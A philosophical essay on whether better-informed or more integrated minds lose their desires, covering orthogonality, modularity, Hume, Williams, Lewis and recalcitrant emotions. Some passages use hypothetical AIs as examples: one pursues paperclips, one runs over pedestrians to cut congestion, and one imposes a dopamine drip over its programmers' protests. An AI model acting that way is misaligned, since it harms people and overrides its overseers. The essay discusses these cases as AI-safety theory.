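# Instrumental and terminal persistence: what a perfectly integrated agent would still want

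## Desires that outlast their reasons, and the argument from modular minds

A desire can outlast a change of belief in two ways. A person may keep wanting something after giving up the belief that was her only reason for wanting it. Or the change of belief may be irrelevant to the desire, and so give her no reason to change it. The difference matters in the philosophy of mind and in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because it determines how many of its desires a mind would lose if it were better informed or better organised.

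Suppose a woman has taken the same herbal syrup for every cold since childhood. She reads the trials, accepts that the syrup does nothing, and would tell a friend not to waste money on it. At her next sore throat, she reaches for the bottle anyway. Her neighbour, who used to give the syrup to her small son, reads the same trials and pours hers down the sink. She still wants the boy to be well and to have a good life, and nothing in the trials could have led her to stop wanting that.

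The boy's flourishing is a *final end* for his mother (writers on AI often say "terminal goal"), meaning that she wants it for its own sake. Her wish to keep syrup in the house was an *instrumental desire*, a desire for something as a means to something else. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same distinction for machines, between goals that a system values in their own right and goals that are merely means to those.

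Instrumental desires belong to a wider class of *belief-dependent desires*, which rest on a belief either that a thing is a means or that it has some attractive feature. For example, a collector wants a certain canvas because he believes that Vermeer painted it. He does not want it as a means to anything, but if he learns that it is a forgery, he loses his reason for wanting it, because he cared about owning a Vermeer.

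*Instrumental lag* is the persistence of a belief-dependent desire, or of the behaviour it produced, after the agent has given up the belief, as with the woman and her syrup. *Terminal persistence* is the persistence of a final end through a change of belief that does not bear on it, as with the mother, who has made no mistake. The two can look much the same to an observer, since in both cases someone learns something and still wants what she wanted before. To establish lag, the observer has to show that the woman has given up the belief and that no new reason has replaced it. If she has come to like the taste or finds the ritual soothing, she has a new reason to take the syrup, so her behaviour is not a case of lag.

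### Modules and the Müller-Lyer illusion

One explanation for why a mind might keep a desire after discarding the reason for it appeals to how minds are built. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on *modules*, specialised parts of the mind that work more or less on their own. He listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is informational *encapsulation*. A system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing an input, it can use only that input and its own store of information, not information held elsewhere in the mind.

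The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two horizontal lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends. The line whose arrowheads point in towards it looks longer than the line whose arrowheads point outwards. A viewer who measures both will correctly believe that they are equal, but the first will still look longer because the visual system has no access to that belief.

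Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune, so childhood surroundings probably help shape the visual system. But an adult who sees the illusion still sees it after measuring the lines. The psychologists and philosophers who emphasize the cultural evidence concede that it does not show that a new belief can change how the lines look to such a person.

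An illusion about a line's length is not a desire, but a groundless fear or a pull towards a useless syrup may work in a similar way, with one part of the mind producing the fear while another holds the facts that would dispel it.

### The orthogonality thesis

A well-known claim about AI implies that a mind built without such barriers need not have sensible goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states this claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." That is, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi for ever,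 and maximising the number of paperclips.

He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they liked.

### The modularity argument

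The idea of divided minds suggests a way to resist Bostrom. Set out in steps, the *modularity argument* runs:

1. People keep wants and fears that they know the facts tell against.
2. They do so because parts of their minds do not share information with one another.
3. A unified AI would have no such divisions.
4. So a unified AI would keep no desire that the facts tell against.
5. The facts tell against arbitrary final ends, such as making paperclips for their own sake.
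6. So a unified AI would drop such ends.

This argument is a reconstruction from pieces published separately, some of them by writers who would reject the rest. For instance, *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives the conclusion as an example of what the thesis denies. In that example, an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

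Everything up to step 4 concerns lag. In the syrup case, the facts "tell against" the desire by refuting the belief on which it rests. If step 4 means only that, a defender of orthogonality can accept it. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as new information comes in, while it has reason to protect its final goals from alteration. An AI that wants only paperclips, and abandons any method of making them that it learns is useless, is good at making paperclips. Only step 5, the claim that facts tell against arbitrary final ends, challenges orthogonality, and there "tell against" must mean more than refuting a belief about means or features. If the phrase changes meaning between the two steps, the conclusion does not follow.

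*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early proposal for a safe AI, describes what Yudkowsky called a cleanly causal goal system. Such a system contains only decisions, beliefs and supergoals, his word for final ends. A subgoal is just a belief that one event leads to another, and an event is desirable only in the sense that the system predicts it will lead to a supergoal. If the system stops predicting this, the event is no longer desirable, so instrumental lag is impossible by construction.

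In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI controls a city's traffic. It wants at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model traffic well, and it wants to model traffic well to reduce congestion. If it learned that the extra memory made no difference to the model, it would stop wanting the memory. In one version, it wants to reduce congestion because people want to get to places on time and it is good to help them, as long as the help doesn't come at someone else's expense. In another version, the AI treats congestion as bad in itself, and Yudkowsky warns that it might start running over pedestrians to raise speeds. Information can flow properly in both AIs. If the first learns that a faster route kills pedestrians, it loses its reason for wanting that route, but the second can understand the same fact just as fully and still want the route.

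Both machines could count as *perfectly integrated agents*, an idealisation in which every belief immediately reaches every desire and decision it bears on. But integration cannot make a belief relevant to an end that it has no bearing on.

### What would count as evidence

Step 1, that people keep wants and fears against their own judgment, is an empirical claim. Philosophers call such emotions and desires *recalcitrant*. The evidence comes from people's reports of fears they regard as groundless, and from experiments. In *outcome devaluation* experiments, researchers make a reward worthless after training and test whether the trained action continues.

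It is harder to show that divided minds are the cause (step 2), because the same persistence could arise in several ways. Fodor's account offers limited support here. He held that perception and language are modular, but that the central systems, which settle what a person believes and decides to do, are not. Explaining stubborn desires in general by encapsulation requires a bolder view, sometimes called massive modularity, on which even reasoning and planning are carried out by modules. Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, among others, defend this view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its proponents use a less stringent definition of a module. Modules in this looser sense may not be encapsulated in the way that step 2 requires.

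Caching is a rival explanation that requires no barriers. The woman's brain may store an estimate of how good it is to take the syrup, called a *cached value*, and use it without recalculating the consequences. A machine might well do the same to save computation, even if it were otherwise unified. If much human lag comes from caching, then step 4 does not follow from the absence of modules, and a unified AI could lag too.

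Other critics of orthogonality start from the opposite picture of the human mind. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues against Bostrom that human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and common sense may not be separable at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. These critics may be right, but it is hard to hold both that human thought and desire are too integrated to separate and that people keep bad desires because their minds are modular, at least without saying which parts are integrated and which are not.

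Step 3 is that an AI would lack such divisions. This is true of a perfectly integrated agent by definition, but it does not follow that any existing machine lacks them. Some critics add that a fully rational AI would be free of weakness of will, but this too describes an ideal. Developers train today's language models rather than writing out a goal system of Yudkowsky's kind for them, so only tests on the models can show whether a fact learned in one setting affects a model's decisions in another.

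An agent can also be intelligent without being unified. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent agent could lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. So even if the modularity argument were sound, a highly intelligent but divided machine might keep its goal of making paperclips, and Bostrom's thesis, which concerns only intelligence, would survive. The argument would do more damage to the stronger version that Arbital sets out, on which an agent with a strange goal need not have any defect in its ability to reflect. If the argument is right, a paperclip maximiser must have such a defect, which keeps it from grasping how pointless its goal is.

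Experiments cannot settle whether the facts count against arbitrary final ends (step 5). An experimenter can show that an agent kept a desire after learning some fact, but not whether the fact was a reason to give up the desire, which is the point in dispute for final ends. On the *Humean view*, reasoning about facts can redirect desires but cannot by itself create or refute a final end, so step 5 is false for any agent, however well integrated. Those who accept step 5 need to explain how a fact could count against a final end.

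Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes closest to providing one in the spirit of the modularity argument. He considers an imagined AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness, and which concludes that it should put everyone on a dopamine drip. Such a machine, he argues, would know that its own reasoning is fallible: its abstract concepts are unclear at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and its searches have to stop early. It would also hear its programmers protest that a drip was not what they meant. To go ahead regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take account of as much context as possible. (His model for the improved design is the human mind, the very thing that step 2 treats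 as the standard case of a divided one.)

Loosemore's argument has some force as an argument about lag. The plan for the drip rests on a belief about what the instruction requires, and an AI that wanted to carry out its programmers' intentions would have good reason to give up the plan on learning that it had misread them. But suppose its final end is to maximise whatever quantity its code in fact maximises. The AI could then believe what its programmers say in protest, make that information available to every part of the system, and still find no reason in it to give up the plan. Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the AI already cares about what its programmers meant.

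A more direct defence of step 5 appeals to moral facts. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung distinguishes two routes to the view that a superintelligence must have morally adequate goals. One holds that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other, and Dung replies that this misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The other combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who grasps such a fact feels some motivation to act on it. If both are true, grasping a moral fact could motivate an agent whose only goal had been to make paperclips. Bostrom answers that an agent might plan and predict impeccably but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp those facts fully. Integration would not supply that faculty, since it only passes on beliefs the agent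 already has.

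## Hume's argument about which desires facts can remove

The Humean view is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued for it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he tries to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He uses "passion" for emotions and desires of every strength. The word covers rage as well as calm and lasting attachments, such as kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason.

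Hume distinguishes reasoning that traces abstract relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, from reasoning that works out causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debt. The arithmetic affects his conduct only by showing him what a payment would achieve, and that would not interest him if he cared about neither the debt nor anything else the money could do. In general, Hume thinks, the prospect of pain or pleasure produces the impulse to act, and reasoning directs that impulse towards whatever is causally connected with the pain or pleasure. He infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could produce one, it could also move a person to act without help from a passion.

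Anyone who thinks that reason can discover that an end is worth pursuing, and not just how to reach it, will object that Hume's starting point, his list of the kinds of reasoning, leaves one out. So he needs an argument that does not depend on the list, and he offers one next.

### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume argues that a passion cannot conflict with truth or reason. Such a conflict is a mismatch between a copy and the thing it represents, and a passion is not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high" does.

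Taken literally, the claim about anger is hard to believe. People are angry with someone, about something, and a few paragraphs later Hume himself describes a resentment that makes him desire another man's punishment. But Hume's argument needs only the weaker claim that wanting something does not involve taking it to be true. If tomorrow is dry, a farmer who believed it would rain was wrong, while a farmer who only wanted rain is disappointed. His desire is about rain, but the dry day does not show it to be false.

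The step from "cannot be false" to "cannot be unreasonable" is more doubtful. Someone who wants to catch the last train, knows that she must leave now, and stays in her chair by the fire may have made no mistake of fact, yet she seems irrational. Hume's account has no obvious way to explain this. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Neil Sinhababu offers an explanation by distinguishing the lasting strength of a desire from the force it exerts at a given moment. A vivid sight or sensation can give a desire more force than its strength warrants, so that the person acts in a way that serves her desires badly overall. A Humean can therefore call the woman irrational without finding fault with any of her ends, because the fault is in the balance between them.

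An opponent of Hume must name a defect other than error to show that a final end is itself unreasonable. Derek Parfit's example is an imagined man who is indifferent to any agony that falls on a future Tuesday. Hume's argument allows for such defects, but it rules out the easiest account of them, which treats a bad end as a kind of error.

Hume accepts the consequences of this argument. He writes that it would not be unreasonable "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. The understanding can neither justify nor condemn these preferences, as long as they don't rest on a false belief or lead to badly chosen means, though Hume recommends neither of them. The same would be true of the desire to count grains of sand in Bostrom's example.

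### The fruit and the useless means

Hume holds that facts can remove a desire that depends on a false belief. He allows that people can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or if it leads them to choose means that will not achieve their end. Even then, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable and not the passion. For example, he may want to do something because he thinks it will bring about some good, and become indifferent to doing it when he discovers that it will not. Or he may desire a fruit because he thinks it is "of an excellent relish", and stop longing for it when someone convinces him that he is mistaken.

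The woman with her syrup fits the example of the useless means. The fruit is different because Hume wants it for how he thinks it tastes, not for what eating it will lead to. He is right that the fruit exists, but by this point he has widened his account from beliefs about what exists to "any supposition" on which a passion rests.

So on Hume's view, facts can remove every belief-dependent desire as well as correct our choice of means. Many of these desires do not look instrumental, such as a collector's desire for a forged Vermeer he believes is real, a disciple's devotion to a fraudulent teacher, or a walker's terror of a rope she takes for a snake. An agent that responded to every relevant fact would lose all of these, and might also find that it had fewer final ends than it supposed. A student who has always wanted to be a barrister, and would say she wanted it for its own sake, may have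 wanted it because she pictured daily speeches to a jury. A week in chambers could end the desire without refuting any belief about what the career was a means to.

When a desire is lost this way, a more general one usually remains. After Hume gives up on the fruit, he still likes delicious food and would be glad of a ripe peach. Some Humeans therefore count the fruit as a means after all, in the sense that eating it would be an instance of eating something delicious, though not a cause of it. The label matters little, because either way he loses his longing for this fruit and keeps his taste for good food.

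### "The moment we perceive"

Hume writes that passions give way "without any opposition" "the moment we perceive" that a supposition is false or a means insufficient. He could mean that the desire depends on the belief, so that someone who longs for a fruit because they believe it tastes good has no reason to want it without that belief. Or he could be predicting that the longing will in fact stop at once.

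Hume's wording supports both the claim about dependence and the prediction. He describes passions as "founded on" suppositions, which is a claim about dependence, and "my longing ceases" describes an event. He also needs the prediction, because he concludes that reason and passion can never compete for control of what people do. If a longing could last a week after its supporting belief had gone, the person would spend that week in something very like the combat he calls impossible.

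The claim about dependence can be true even when the prediction fails. The woman who still reaches for her syrup no longer believes that it cures colds, but she still wants it. Her case refutes the prediction only because her desire did depend on that belief. If it never had, its outlasting the belief would be unsurprising and would not count as instrumental lag.

A defender of the prediction can say that she must have some other passion, and an observer can sometimes check this, for instance by seeing whether any other warm sweet drink would satisfy her. But if the only evidence for the extra passion is that she keeps taking the syrup, no behaviour could count against the prediction. Hume's own book describes a difficult case for the prediction, in which a man hung from a high tower in an iron cage trembles although he knows he is safe.

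Hume's sentence about "the moment we perceive" is therefore at best too optimistic a description of people, though it exactly describes a perfectly integrated agent, such as Yudkowsky's cleanly causal goal system. But Hume's remark about the scratched finger would apply to such an agent too, however well its parts communicated.

### Gin, petrol and reasons for action

The philosopher Bernard Williams built the claim about dependence into a theory of what people have reason to do. His *Internal and external reasons* (1981) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though he thinks he does and drinking it would be rational relative to his false belief.

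On his account, a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The man with the bottle illustrates both conditions. His desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin involves no mistake, but this bottle will not satisfy it. Learning the truth would remove the basis for his desire to drink the contents and leave any basis for his desire for gin unchanged. Because the theory concerns reasons and not feelings, it implies that he has no reason to drink from the bottle even before he learns the truth, and that he would still have none if he went on feeling drawn to it afterwards.

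Williams thinks reflection can change desires in more ways than Hume's examples suggest. A person may want a change only because she has not clearly imagined what it would be like, and may stop wanting it once she does. But he also thinks some indifference can survive any amount of reflection. He considers a man who needs medicine and consistently denies any interest in preserving his health. People who insist that this man has a reason to take the medicine usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well. If they became sure he did not, and still insisted he had a reason, they would be attributing to him what Williams calls an external reason, one that applies to a person whatever he wants.

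He doubts that external reasons exist. To be moved by one, someone who does not already care would have to reason her way to a new motive without any existing motive to start from. If giving up counting would serve nothing the sand-counter cares about, any reason for it to give up would have to be external. So anyone who accepts step 5 of the modularity argument, that the facts count against arbitrary final ends, has to explain how external reasons are possible.

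### Desire in, desire out

Williams leaves open which psychological processes change people's desires. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) argues that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises, a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!" The man's discovery that the bottle contains petrol can lead him to stop wanting what is in it, but only in combination with his desire for gin. Sinhababu's clearest cases of desires that reasoning neither creates nor eliminates are hunger, thirst and lust.

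The philosopher Stephen Darwall proposed a counterexample. Roberta grows up in comfort, with only a vague idea that people suffer elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who have diseased lungs, low wages and employers who break the law to keep out unions. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. According to Darwall, her new awareness of the suffering is enough to explain her decision, even if she had no earlier desire to relieve it.

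Sinhababu replies that her shock is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel dismay when they learn that something they are averse to is more common than they had thought, and an aversion to suffering could easily lie dormant through a sheltered childhood. He adds a second viewer, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and is a little sadistic. Pinkerton sees the same film just as vividly and then looks for a summer job breaking the union. The two viewers learn the same facts but form opposite desires, so the facts alone do not determine which desire a viewer will form.

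The reply shows that a Humean can explain Roberta, but not that Darwall's explanation is wrong, since Darwall could say that Pinkerton has failed to respond to a reason that exists. Sinhababu appeals to simplicity to choose between the two explanations. Both sides already need desires to explain why hungry people eat, and only the anti-Humean needs a further process by which beliefs produce desires on their own. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between theories of human psychology, but it gives much weaker support to claims about what all minds must be like.

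Sinhababu defends his theory only as true of human beings and says he does not think it is a necessary truth. A machine that reasoned from beliefs alone to a new final end would therefore be compatible with his arguments. It would also be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom can allow that some possible minds are not Humean, as long as some highly intelligent ones are.

The 2009 principle limits how reasoning can change desires but doesn't imply that reasoning always makes the changes it can, so the woman with the syrup is not a counterexample. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) makes the stronger claim that reasoning eliminates the desire for a means if and only if it eliminates the combination of a desire for an end and a belief that the means would make that end more likely. It also claims that people are motivated to act only when they have such a combination.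 Read strictly, this brings back Hume's prediction. If the woman has really stopped believing that syrup helps, and has no other use for it, she should feel no pull towards the bottle. Sinhababu presents the theory as empirical, so well-documented cases of instrumental lag would count against it, or at least oblige him to find the hidden desire or belief in each.

He is stricter still about final ends. According to a review of his book *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that reasoning never changes intrinsic desires. He accuses Michael Smith, who also defends a Humean theory of motivation, of betraying Hume by allowing that the belief that an action is right can produce a new desire to do it. If Smith is right, a well-integrated agent that came to believe its final end was wrong might reason its way to a different one.

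### A drug that turns out to be inert

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, expresses Hume's division of labour in two functions. One, P, records how probable the agent considers each possibility. The other, u, records how good each complete outcome w would be by the agent's own lights. The value of an act A is the average of u over all the outcomes, weighted by how probable each is given A:

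V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w), summed over every outcome w

When the agent learns some fact E, she replaces P(w | A) with P(w | A and E) throughout and leaves u alone.

Suppose a patient values recovery at 10, and values the expense and nausea of taking a certain drug at -1. She believes her chance of recovery is 0.8 with the drug and 0.3 without it. Then she learns that the drug is inert.

| Outcome | Value (u) | Probability before | Probability after |
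|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug and recovers | 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Takes the drug and stays ill | −1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Does without and recovers | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Does without and stays ill | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the news, taking the drug scores 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7, compared with 3 for doing without. Afterwards it scores 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2, which is less than 3, so she should stop taking it. The figures in the value column have not changed. Recovery is still worth 10 to her, and she would want a drug that worked and had the same downside as much as she had wanted this one.

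Her desire for the drug can also fade gradually. If she is unsure of the news and assigns probability q to the drug working as she first believed, taking it scores 2 + 5q. The score falls steadily with q, and she should stop taking the drug once q drops below one in five.

The formula treats Hume's fruit the same way as the drug. If he learns that the fruit is bland, the outcomes in which he eats something delicious become less probable, so the value of picking the fruit falls. The calculation works the same way whether the belief he lost was about the fruit's effects or its flavour. An agent who stored the value 7 for the drug and never recalculated it would keep taking the drug, but the formula describes an agent who always recalculates.

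None of this proves Hume right. The rule for learning applies to the probabilities, and u stays the same only because the modeler holds it fixed. The modeler could add a rule by which learning certain facts also changes u, and the arithmetic would still work. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, call the standard theory "perfectly compatible with Humean doctrine". An opponent of Hume could also use the theory, but would have to add a constraint that ties desires to beliefs.

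### Could desires track beliefs about the good?

One natural constraint is that a rational agent wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. If so, news about what is good could change what she wanted for its own sake, just as news about the drug changed whether she wanted to take it. An agent uncertain about its own ends might learn in roughly this way. David Lewis, a Humean, tried to show that the constraint is incoherent.

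*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1988) begins with an appointments committee choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. One member reluctantly votes for Meane because she believes the appointment would be good, and an anti-Humean concludes that a belief has overcome her desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that her wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one, which Hume would have called a calm passion. *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1996) summarizes Hume's position as the view that belief is the slave of desire.

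This answer leaves an opponent free to say that the cold desire is nothing over and above the belief, or at least always matches it. Lewis turned that suggestion into an equation, the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(Å)

Here Å stands for the proposition that A would be good, and Lewis scales V to run from 0 to 1.

A numerical example shows the difficulty he found. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and suppose that the voter considers A and Å independent, each with a probability of one half. The four combinations have a probability of one quarter each, and by the thesis V(A) is one half. Now a reliable colleague says only that at least one of the two propositions is true. This eliminates the combination in which both are false, and the other three rise to one third each. Å is true in two of them, so its probability is now two thirds. But V(A) is an average over outcomes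 in which Meane gets the job, and the colleague's remark is true in all of those, so it does not change their relative probabilities. V(A) is still one half and no longer equals the probability of Å. An agent could preserve the equation only by breaking the rules for learning from evidence, and Lewis thought it better to give up the equation.

The argument assumes that learning a fact does not change the values of outcomes, the same assumption that kept the value of recovery at 10. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) argue against the form of it that Lewis relied on, that learning A does not change how desirable A is. In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day would not be thrilled to hear that she will, and once she is certain of it, the news is worth nothing to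 her. So learning A does change V(A), and Lewis's proof fails.

The drug example still holds, because this changes only the scale's neutral point. A patient who is certain she will recover no longer finds the news exciting, but she still ranks recovering above staying ill. Bradley and Stefánsson emphasize that the ranking of outcomes can stay the same while the numbers change. They concede that this will not satisfy anyone who treats the numbers as basic, but they see little reason to treat them that way.

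The equation still fails as it stands, because it measures how sure someone is that a thing is good but not how good it would be. If two friends, Ann and Bob, fell overboard, anyone on the boat would be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good and equally certain about saving Bob, and would find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. But a probability cannot be twice a number that is already close to 1.

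In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) recommends to both sides an alternative that avoids this problem. He proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness, meaning the average of how good it might be, weighted by probability. Saving two friends can then count for twice as much as saving one. Broome holds that this is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson agree, provided that the content of propositions about value can vary. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

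Even if some version of the thesis survives, it does not follow that a well-informed agent must give up an end like making paperclips. Humeans can accept that desires track beliefs about the good, because an agent might have a standing desire for whatever is good. Hume lists a "general appetite to good" among the calm passions. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that a subjectivist can read "A is good" as meaning that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. A machine whose considered desires were all for paperclips could correctly believe that more paperclips would be good in that sense, and want them exactly as much as the thesis requires.

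## Fears and wants that people keep against their own judgment

In Book 1 of the *Treatise*, Hume describes a man in an iron cage who trembles when he looks down, even though he knows that the bars will hold. Hume says in Book 2 that a passion gives way the moment someone sees that it rests on a false supposition, but this man's fear persists even though he knows the supposition is false.

Hume explains the fear by custom, his word for the mind's habit of moving from one thing to whatever has usually gone with it. Having nothing solid underfoot is essential to a fall, while the sight of the ground far below only tends to accompany one. That sight is still enough to make the man think of falling, with more force than a daydream would have, and the thought frightens him. His fear then makes the thought more vivid, which makes him more afraid.

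Hume could reconcile the two passages. He thinks a belief is just an idea with enough force and vivacity, so he could say that the man half believes he will fall, and that his fear still rests on a supposition. But if the trembling is the only evidence for this half-belief, the reply has the same weakness as positing a hidden passion to explain why the woman still takes her syrup.

### What is wrong with fearing a harmless dog

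A recalcitrant emotion is one that exists "despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with it". Most later writers take this definition from D'Arms and Jacobson's *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)* (2003). The usual example is fear of a neighbour's dog, Fido. In Hagit Benbaji's version, from *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013), a dog bit Jane when she was a child, and she has feared dogs ever since, including a puppy that she knows could not hurt her.

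Philosophers first used such cases against the theory that emotions are judgments. If fearing Fido is judging him dangerous, then Jane judges both that he is dangerous and that he isn't. People do sometimes contradict themselves, but recalcitrant emotions are common, and critics found it implausible that every one of them involves a direct contradiction. Some turned to the view that emotions are more like perceptions. A pencil in a glass of water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and she has made no mistake. If Jane's fear is like that, she has made no mistake either, yet most people think she should stop being afraid or change her mind about the dog. According to Grzankowski's *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, the judgment theory therefore implies too much conflict in Jane, and the perceptual theory implies none.

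Michael Brady argues that a frightened person is on the lookout for threats and ready to run, which inclines her to believe that she is in danger. Someone who fears what she judges to be safe is therefore inclined to accept a view she has already rejected, and she wastes attention and energy, like someone "preparing for a race that we see no need to run". Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, sets out the objection that merely having an inclination isn't irrational. Someone watching a campfire may briefly feel inclined to put his hand in the flames, but he isn't irrational unless he does it. A passenger who is terrified of flying and boards the plane anyway seems to deserve credit for it.

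Sabine Döring concludes that people are not irrational merely for having an emotion that conflicts with their judgment, but become so when they act on it or reason from it. Armitage agrees, but doubts that such reasoning always involves a contradiction. A nervous passenger can work out what to do when the plane goes down without judging that it will. She treats the crash as a fact for the purpose of planning, without the kind of reason that would normally justify doing so.

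Benbaji compares recalcitrant emotion to weakness of will. Someone who takes a third slice of cake against her better judgment is responding to a reason, the taste, though her reasons to stop are better. Jane's fear also responds to some reason, perhaps the bite, which her other evidence about Fido outweighs. Grzankowski's own proposal concerns only how the fear and the judgment are related. According to *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a call for papers from the philosophy journal Synthese, he holds that if either is satisfied, the other logically cannot be.

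These diagnoses matter for the modularity argument because they locate the failure differently. If Jane's fear is like an illusion, what she knows about Fido never reaches it. If Benbaji is right, her fear responds to reasons but comes from giving too much weight to a poor one. Better communication between the parts of her mind would then not be enough to cure her, because the reasons could still be weighed badly. Grzankowski's proposal doesn't specify a mechanism, since two attitudes can be incompatible whatever produced them.

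Grzankowski adds that the tension can arise even when the emotion doesn't last. A walker turns a corner, sees a large, brightly coloured snake and is frightened. Then she recognises the pattern of a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, calms down and walks on. She was briefly in Jane's position before she calmed down, as Hume predicts in Book 2 that everyone will.

### Groundless fears and conflicting ones

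Some of the disagreement may come from the examples. Majeed argues in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions* that philosophers have used one label for at least two phenomena. Some emotions are groundless, meaning that they don't rest on any judgment about their object, and some conflict with a judgment. An emotion can have either feature or both.

He draws on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who described two routes by which a sight can set off fear. The fast route runs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, directly to the amygdala, a deep brain structure active in fear. The slower route passes through the cortex, and the person consciously sees the thing. A hiker whose fear comes by the fast route may jump before she has formed any view of the shape on the path. Her fear has no ground, but it doesn't conflict with any of her beliefs if she has no opinion about whether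 the thing is safe. Jane's fear might have a ground, such as an unconscious judgment that Fido is dangerous, which contradicts her conscious one. Or it might come by the fast route and conflict with what she already believed about Fido.

Majeed thinks these states differ in how irrational they are. They also differ in what would end them. If Jane's fear rests on an unconscious judgment, it should end when the evidence against that judgment corrects it. If the fear never rested on a judgment, her knowledge would have to act on it directly.

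In a note on phobias, D'Arms and Jacobson also suggest that a man who dreads flying may have learned that he panics on planes, and may fear the panic itself. He is right to expect it, so his fear conflicts with none of his judgments, although at the departure gate he would look like someone who thinks planes are unsafe. They also suggest looking at a phobic's behaviour as a whole, which resembles ordinary fear less closely than the avoidance alone does. For example, the same man might put his children on a flight without worrying.

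### Would an encapsulated fear system explain it?

Step 2 of the modularity argument holds that people keep such fears because parts of their minds do not share information. If Jane's fear system were encapsulated, or unable to use information held elsewhere in her mind, it would have stored a link between dogs and danger when the dog bit her. Seeing any dog would now activate that link and set off a racing heart, tense muscles and an urge to back away. However certain she was that this dog is a harmless puppy, she would still be afraid, because the system could not use that knowledge.

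One reason to want a system like this is that someone facing a mugger has no time to review everything she knows. According to Majeed's *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa thinks a person always knows far too much to check every item for relevance, even when she isn't in a hurry. Emotions help by making a few considerations salient and shutting out the rest, and in this respect they imitate the encapsulation of perception.

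The account fits Jane well, and many philosophers of emotion have cited cases like hers in its favour. But an emotion's resistance to thought is only one of the marks of a module. In their *Introduction* to a collection on modularity and the emotions, Faucher and Tappolet note that people are especially tempted to infer a module from this one mark if they think that modules are a natural kind, whose marks reliably occur together. Without that premise, this resistance does not establish that a module is involved. Faucher and Tappolet also distinguish six things that researchers have called modules. One is any component that a psychologist draws as a box in a diagram, and nobody disputes that emotions have modules in that sense.

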